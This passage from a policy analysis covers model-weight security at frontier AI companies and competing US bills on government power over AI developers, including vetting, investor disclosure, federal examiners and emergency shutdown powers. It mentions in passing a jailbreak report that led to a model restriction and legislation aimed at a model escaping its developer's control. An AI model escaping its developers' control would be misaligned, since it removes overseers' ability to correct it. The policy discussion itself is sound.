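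Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised twice in 2025, uses RAND's levels directly. The February version recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. But these were recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind said that whether it followed them might depend on whether other developers did. A company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will lose ground to them, and a spy can steal a similar model from a rival instead.

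### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can read a company's list of security measures and see which certificates it holds. Anthropic has several, including one for ISO 27001, a common international standard for managing information security. Such a certificate shows that an auditor found a working security programme, but not that the programme would stop China's Ministry of State Security.

It is also hard to judge how well companies protect their models from the few published numbers. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its staff working on security. In May 2025 it reported 5.2 percent, a figure that included "security-adjacent" jobs.

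Companies have good reason to keep details of their defences secret, since a full description would help an attacker. Anthropic removes parts of its roadmap before publishing it, but gives the complete version to every full-time employee. If Jacob Coxon is right that China has spies at the company, the Chinese government could read the removed parts.

According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the underlying problem is that companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a dangerous capability would have triggered expensive requirements.

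Outside experts could check a company's security without publishing its secrets. RAND's SL4 includes regular attempts to steal the company's own weights, and a trusted tester could report how often those attempts succeeded without revealing the methods used. Amodei has also proposed that every frontier developer take in permanent outside evaluators with access like an employee's. In an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that they could check whether a company follows the practices it describes. Anthropic has committed to taking in such evaluators, but they would give spies more people to target.

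### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 after a disagreement about security. He had worked on the company's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he sent it to some board members after a serious security incident, which made OpenAI's management unhappy. He also said that the human resources department gave him a formal warning and told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

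OpenAI dismissed him for allegedly leaking information. By his account, the leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he thought sensitive. He said the company objected to a line about planning for highly general AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said that someone at OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

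OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security. It told the New York Times that, before he joined, it had dealt with the 2023 break-in at its internal forum and informed the board.

Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner shared a document with outsiders, so the dispute is mostly about whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for the same thing. The best evidence would be OpenAI's personnel records and its treatment of other employees who asked outside researchers for comments, but neither is public. In 2025 the company adopted stricter security controls of the kind his memo implied it needed, which suggests he had a point about security but doesn't show why he lost his job.

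### What security costs

Strict security slows research. A scientist who needs a colleague's approval for an experiment has to wait for it, and one who works on an isolated network can't look up a paper or download code on the same computer. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

A company might put off strict security controls because they slow its research. If they slow it by 10 percent, the company loses about five weeks of progress a year. Suppose it is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals and a theft would erase that lead. The controls would then save more time than they take only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than about 20 percentage points. This rough calculation counts only the company's lead. If thieves used the model to attack hospitals or power stations, most of the harm would fall on other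 people, so a company that considers only its own interests will do too little to protect its models.

Some researchers may also prefer to work for a competitor with looser rules, so a company that reads their messages, interviews their friends and restricts their next job has to offer them something in return. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests asking staff which controls they would accept before choosing any, and offering counselling and flexible hours to those under the most pressure.

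Researchers from China have another reason to leave if they think the company distrusts them. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's anti-China statements accounted for about 40 percent of his decision. He didn't claim that the company had treated him as a spy. American law generally forbids employers to choose staff by national origin. A company can make its vetting less alienating by asking everyone the same questions about undisclosed jobs, debts and foreign funding.

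Rules meant to keep secrets from spies can also hide misconduct. RAND's SL4 calls for companies to put leak prevention ahead of other organisational goals. A company that took this literally might treat an employee who warns a regulator about a dangerous model much like one who sells its secrets. Companies can also abuse confidentiality for reasons unrelated to spying. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

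Anthropic has an internal channel for reporting suspected breaches of its safety policy and bans retaliation against those who use it. In 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But employees can report only what they see, and most of them can't see the work in a compartmented project.

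## The policy debate: what rules should govern state influence

Rules that keep foreign states out of an AI company usually give its own government more power over it. Someone has to decide which engineers to trust, which investors to accept and whether the model weights are secure enough, and a federal agency is the obvious choice. The agency could then use the same powers against a company that had displeased the White House. Congress is mostly debating how to stop dangerous models, but its bills would also determine how much of this power officials get and who can overrule them.

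### Vetting the people who handle weights

A vetting law would require anyone with access to model weights to pass a government background check. Operators of American nuclear power plants already send workers' fingerprints to the FBI before giving them unescorted access. Officials can search intelligence files, so a government check can catch things that an employer can't. But if the government rejects someone, the company has to accept the decision without seeing those files.

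An appeal might not help much. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' complaints could not review the merits of a refused security clearance. If AI vetting worked the same way, an official who wanted to hurt a developer could delay clearing its staff, and the motive would be hard to prove. A fairer law would give the company at least an outline of the reasons and let someone outside the agency review the file.

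A stricter law would bar foreign nationals altogether, as the June export order briefly did to Anthropic's foreign staff. That would have kept Linwei Ding away from Google's files, but it would also shut out many of the best researchers in the country. Lawmakers don't seem to favor either version. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists safety standards, independent testing and incident reports among the leading ideas in Congress, but not staff vetting.

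### Naming foreign investors

A disclosure law would make developers publish the names of their foreign state investors and the rights those investors received. Lowering the usual reporting threshold from 5 percent to 1 percent would reveal the stakes that Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's GIC hold in Anthropic. The law would also have to cover state money invested through venture funds, as well as board observer seats and technical briefings.

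Requiring AI companies to disclose their foreign investors gives the home government little new power as long as the list is public. If only officials could read it, they could use it to pressure a company, for example by threatening a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Even a good disclosure law would miss foreign money that goes to politicians' businesses, such as the Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial.

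The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the private organisations that would check developers' safety to disclose who funds them, so that officials can confirm these organisations are independent of the AI industry. The rule doesn't mention independence from foreign governments. That looks like an oversight, since a state could learn a lot about a developer by funding its auditor.

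### Security standards and federal examiners

Some security advocates want the government to treat AI developers much like defence contractors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and publish the safeguards for each level within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies, with full access to buildings and models, to check that the safeguards protect the models from theft and misuse.

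The argument for stationing government examiners at AI companies is that an inspection after an accident comes too late. The Pentagon already stations its own staff in contractors' factories. The American government also might know what China's intelligence service is planning, while a developer can't, so standards written with help from spy agencies should address the real threats better than a company's guesses would.

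The framework would confine examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. But an examiner could still demand changes to what a model refuses to do by treating those refusals as a national security risk. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons as such a risk, and the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the Pentagon's designations.

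Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the National Security Agency to review AI models. He and a Republican colleague introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

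The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to make recommendations, which a developer would generally have to follow before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline is a useful check because the government could otherwise easily hurt a company by delaying a release without giving a reason. However, it would not help a developer that thinks the recommendations are wrong.

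A milder bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would mainly require information sharing. Developers would have seven days to report stolen model weights and other dangerous events to the Commerce Department, which could pass the reports to intelligence agencies, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, so the executive branch couldn't withhold them from Congress.

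The other bill, from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would let developers share information about distillation and other foreign attacks. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), it includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour and would let the attorney general seek injunctions against non-federal participants. These safeguards apply to the companies but not to the officials who might use the information.

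### Limits on officials

According to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and four other Democrats wrote to the administration in early August about its "unpredictable approach" to frontier AI. They asked for information that companies in most regulated industries could look up: what standards officials use to judge a model a national security risk, what legal authority supports the export-control orders, which agencies decide, and what recourse a company has.

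The senators argued mainly on commercial grounds, warning that customers who feared a sudden shutdown would move to foreign models, including Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that customers are drawn more by the lower cost of Chinese models and the freedom to download and adapt them, though he agreed that the administration's unpredictability makes the problem worse. He is probably right about what drives customers, but a company would deserve reasons and an appeal even if it lost no customers.

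Congress could also settle some of these questions by law instead of leaving them to officials. The HALO Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff introduced in June, would write safeguards on lethal autonomous strikes and domestic mass surveillance into law, according to his office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. If the law had already forbidden the uses that worried Anthropic, the company could have accepted that wording without giving up either of its two restrictions.

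Informal requests are harder to control than orders. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, so there was no order to appeal. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the long June draft from which the FRONTIER Act came included a study of "jawboning", or informal government pressure on AI companies. Requiring officials to put each request in writing and send a copy to Congress would do more to control this pressure than a study.

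The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to suspend their models, including by cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, points out that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law in June. A law written for the purpose would be cleaner, but keeping a shutdown mechanism ready would also make it easier for an official to suspend a model for a bad reason.

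### Four drafts

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three main bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated a draft of a fourth bill.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | Private organisations with a government licence | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce |
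| Who can stop a model | Commerce secretary, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | The regulator, by refusing approval | Commerce secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| State AI laws | Stronger ones survive (November revision) | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Overrides some |
| Status in early December 2026 | July version in committee; revision lacks its original Republican co-author | Introduced by Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Private draft |

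FRONTIER's July version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need to be reviewed by the licensed assessors. Officials would write the detailed rules through the ordinary public procedure, which lets companies read and comment on a proposal before it takes effect. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do this with the classified threshold in the current review.

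But the commerce secretary would appoint the official who licenses the assessors, and that official could revoke a licence, for example if new technology made an assessor's methods obsolete. An assessor might therefore hesitate to approve a model the government disliked. The July text also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the bill does little about what the state might do with a powerful model.

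ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, has the opposite complaint, that FRONTIER lets developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since toughened the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her revision would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the revision.

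MONITOR would give the government more routine power, because developers would need its approval to release any advanced model. Schiff also signed Gillibrand's letter. The two positions are consistent, because the letter objected to unpredictable decisions and a licensing law could make decisions more predictable. MONITOR's effect on predictability would depend on how precisely it defines the grounds for refusing a model.

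The SAFE AI draft would intervene the most in how companies operate. Government evaluators would test models before developers could use them, even internally. CAISI, the testing office, could limit how fast a company's models improve or require people to stay involved in AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises due process and limits the draft's emergency power to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

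Hashim and colleagues note that the commerce secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. They worry mainly that AI will have advanced by then. The delay is also a problem for a company that fears political pressure, because the secretary could halt models during those 18 months with no permanent safety standards in place. The sponsors could fix this by making companies' rights to be given reasons and to appeal take effect on the same day as the emergency power.

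Anthropic's draft puts the tightest limits on officials. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

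Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the draft bill would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. The company told Bloomberg (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*) that these were "sensible policies" and would let the government block dangerous deployments. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, because the Pentagon blacklisted it and Commerce shut it down in the same year, but it also has an obvious interest in making that judge hard to convince.

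Dario Amodei went further on 30 November. He proposed independent safety tests, with government authority to block unsafe models, and possibly a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### The June order under each draft

The drafts are easier to compare when each is applied to the jailbreak report that led Lutnick to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

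Under Anthropic's draft, he would have needed to show a judge evidence that nobody has yet published. If the flaws were as minor as Anthropic says, he would probably have lost. If the jailbreak gave users access to the model's full hacking abilities, as press reports suggested, he might have won, but only after a hearing. There might not be time for a hearing in a real emergency, so a judge would need the power to grant a short halt within hours.

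Under the July version of FRONTIER, the secretary could have suspended the models himself if he found an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's reply that GPT-5.5 could do the same work might not have helped, because the bill excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the other source is a foundation model, as GPT-5.5 is.

Under MONITOR, the argument would have happened before the 9 June launch, when no customers yet depended on Fable 5. SAFE AI's resident evaluators could have tried the jailbreak themselves, which would have been much better than the verbal evidence Anthropic says it received. Even people who distrust the government therefore have a good reason to want its staff inside a company.

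### The administration's preference for promises

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. A draft of the June executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before release, but the final version reduced this to 30, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. After several AI executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reported.

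A better argument for promises is that they can change as quickly as the models do, while most of SAFE AI would not take effect for 18 months. A statute would also give permanent power over AI companies to every future administration, including ones its authors would not trust.

In practice, the voluntary system gives officials wide discretion because its rules remain unpublished. Intelligence officials also have a large part in it. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The force set the 31 December deadline for developers to hire outside auditors.

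In May, before the order was issued, Hatheway (2026) objected to this kind of arrangement in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. She thought it was unsafe to depend on the judgement of a few chief executives, but that a review run by intelligence staff and shaped by technology companies would be no better. She wanted testers who are independent of both intelligence staff and technology companies. Such testers are hard to find because most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

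### Those who fear the companies more

Some politicians think the government has too little power over AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Jensen Huang's conduct at Nvidia showed why "he cannot be trusted" to operate without meaningful regulation, AP reported. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AP that developers' pursuit of AI beyond human intelligence was like Russian roulette. On this view, an official who abuses licensing powers does less harm than a company that loses control of its model, and voters can at least remove the elected leader the official answers to.

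Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed the most far-reaching plan short of a ban. Under her plan, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. Its board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a safety specialist, and its executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

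Jayapal's plan, a framework that is not yet a bill, would check the president by giving Congress the decision about the largest companies. But a developer that needs a majority in Congress to stay in business would have to please many politicians, some of whom might want changes to its models that are unrelated to safety. The plan would also ban cross-ownership between AI companies, but it doesn't define "AI company".

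Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban "superintelligence", AI that could match or exceed human abilities or overpower people. A ban leaves officials less room for favouritism than a licensing system does, because no company could get permission. But somebody would still have to decide whether a particular model counted as superintelligence, and that decision would be worth a lot of money to the model's owner and its rivals.

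### Allies and the European alternative

Domestic checks on US officials do little to protect customers abroad. Giving developers a right to appeal would help a British hospital only if its developer chose to use that right. Senator Gillibrand asked in her letter how officials would avoid cutting off allied users, but allied governments can't vote in US elections or subpoena US officials.

Since June, several governments and companies have looked for ways to depend less on the US government. The European Commission has announced a technological sovereignty package, and a group of British-based firms that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, according to RUSI. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. But Bresnick warns that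 China could stop releasing updates, and Chinese officials already seem to be debating whether to keep their best models from foreigners.

In 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A similar promise from AI developers would offer some reassurance, though a company facing criminal penalties might still have to switch off its model while it waited for a ruling.

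The European Union's powers over AI developers are set out in published law, which also sets conditions on how officials use them. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, each demand for documents or information must state its legal basis and purpose. Under Article 92, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, but only if the documents aren't enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Developers can challenge any resulting fines in the EU's courts.

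The EU's public rules have not made it easy for regulators and outside evaluators to get access to AI developers. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term. The EU AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have helped in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

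The US government has a reason to keep its threshold for models' hacking ability secret, because publishing the exact tests could help a developer train a model to score just below it. That doesn't justify keeping the rest of the process secret, since the government could classify the tests and still publish which agency decides, how long that agency may take, what happens to a model that fails, and how to appeal.

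### What January may change

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Sponsors of the current bills will have to reintroduce them. In the Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

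That makes the support of SAFE AI's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, worth more than one vote, and Obernolte's absence from the new FRONTIER a real loss. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings where both parties want the same thing, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, while some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one.

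State governments may act before the federal government does. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and the three main bills in Congress would let stronger state laws stand. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argues that the president can't override those laws by executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). State laws can therefore restrain a company even when the White House is friendly to it, but they also give fifty more governments some power over AI developers.

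From January, Democratic committee chairs could open investigations without Trump's signature. They could subpoena the unpublished review framework, the evidence behind Lutnick's letter and the records of officials' requests to OpenAI, though the administration may resist. The chairs could also press the companies in hearings. Senator Ed Markey predicted on election night that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" for all their subpoenas. He was replying to someone who had suggested televised trials of technology executives.
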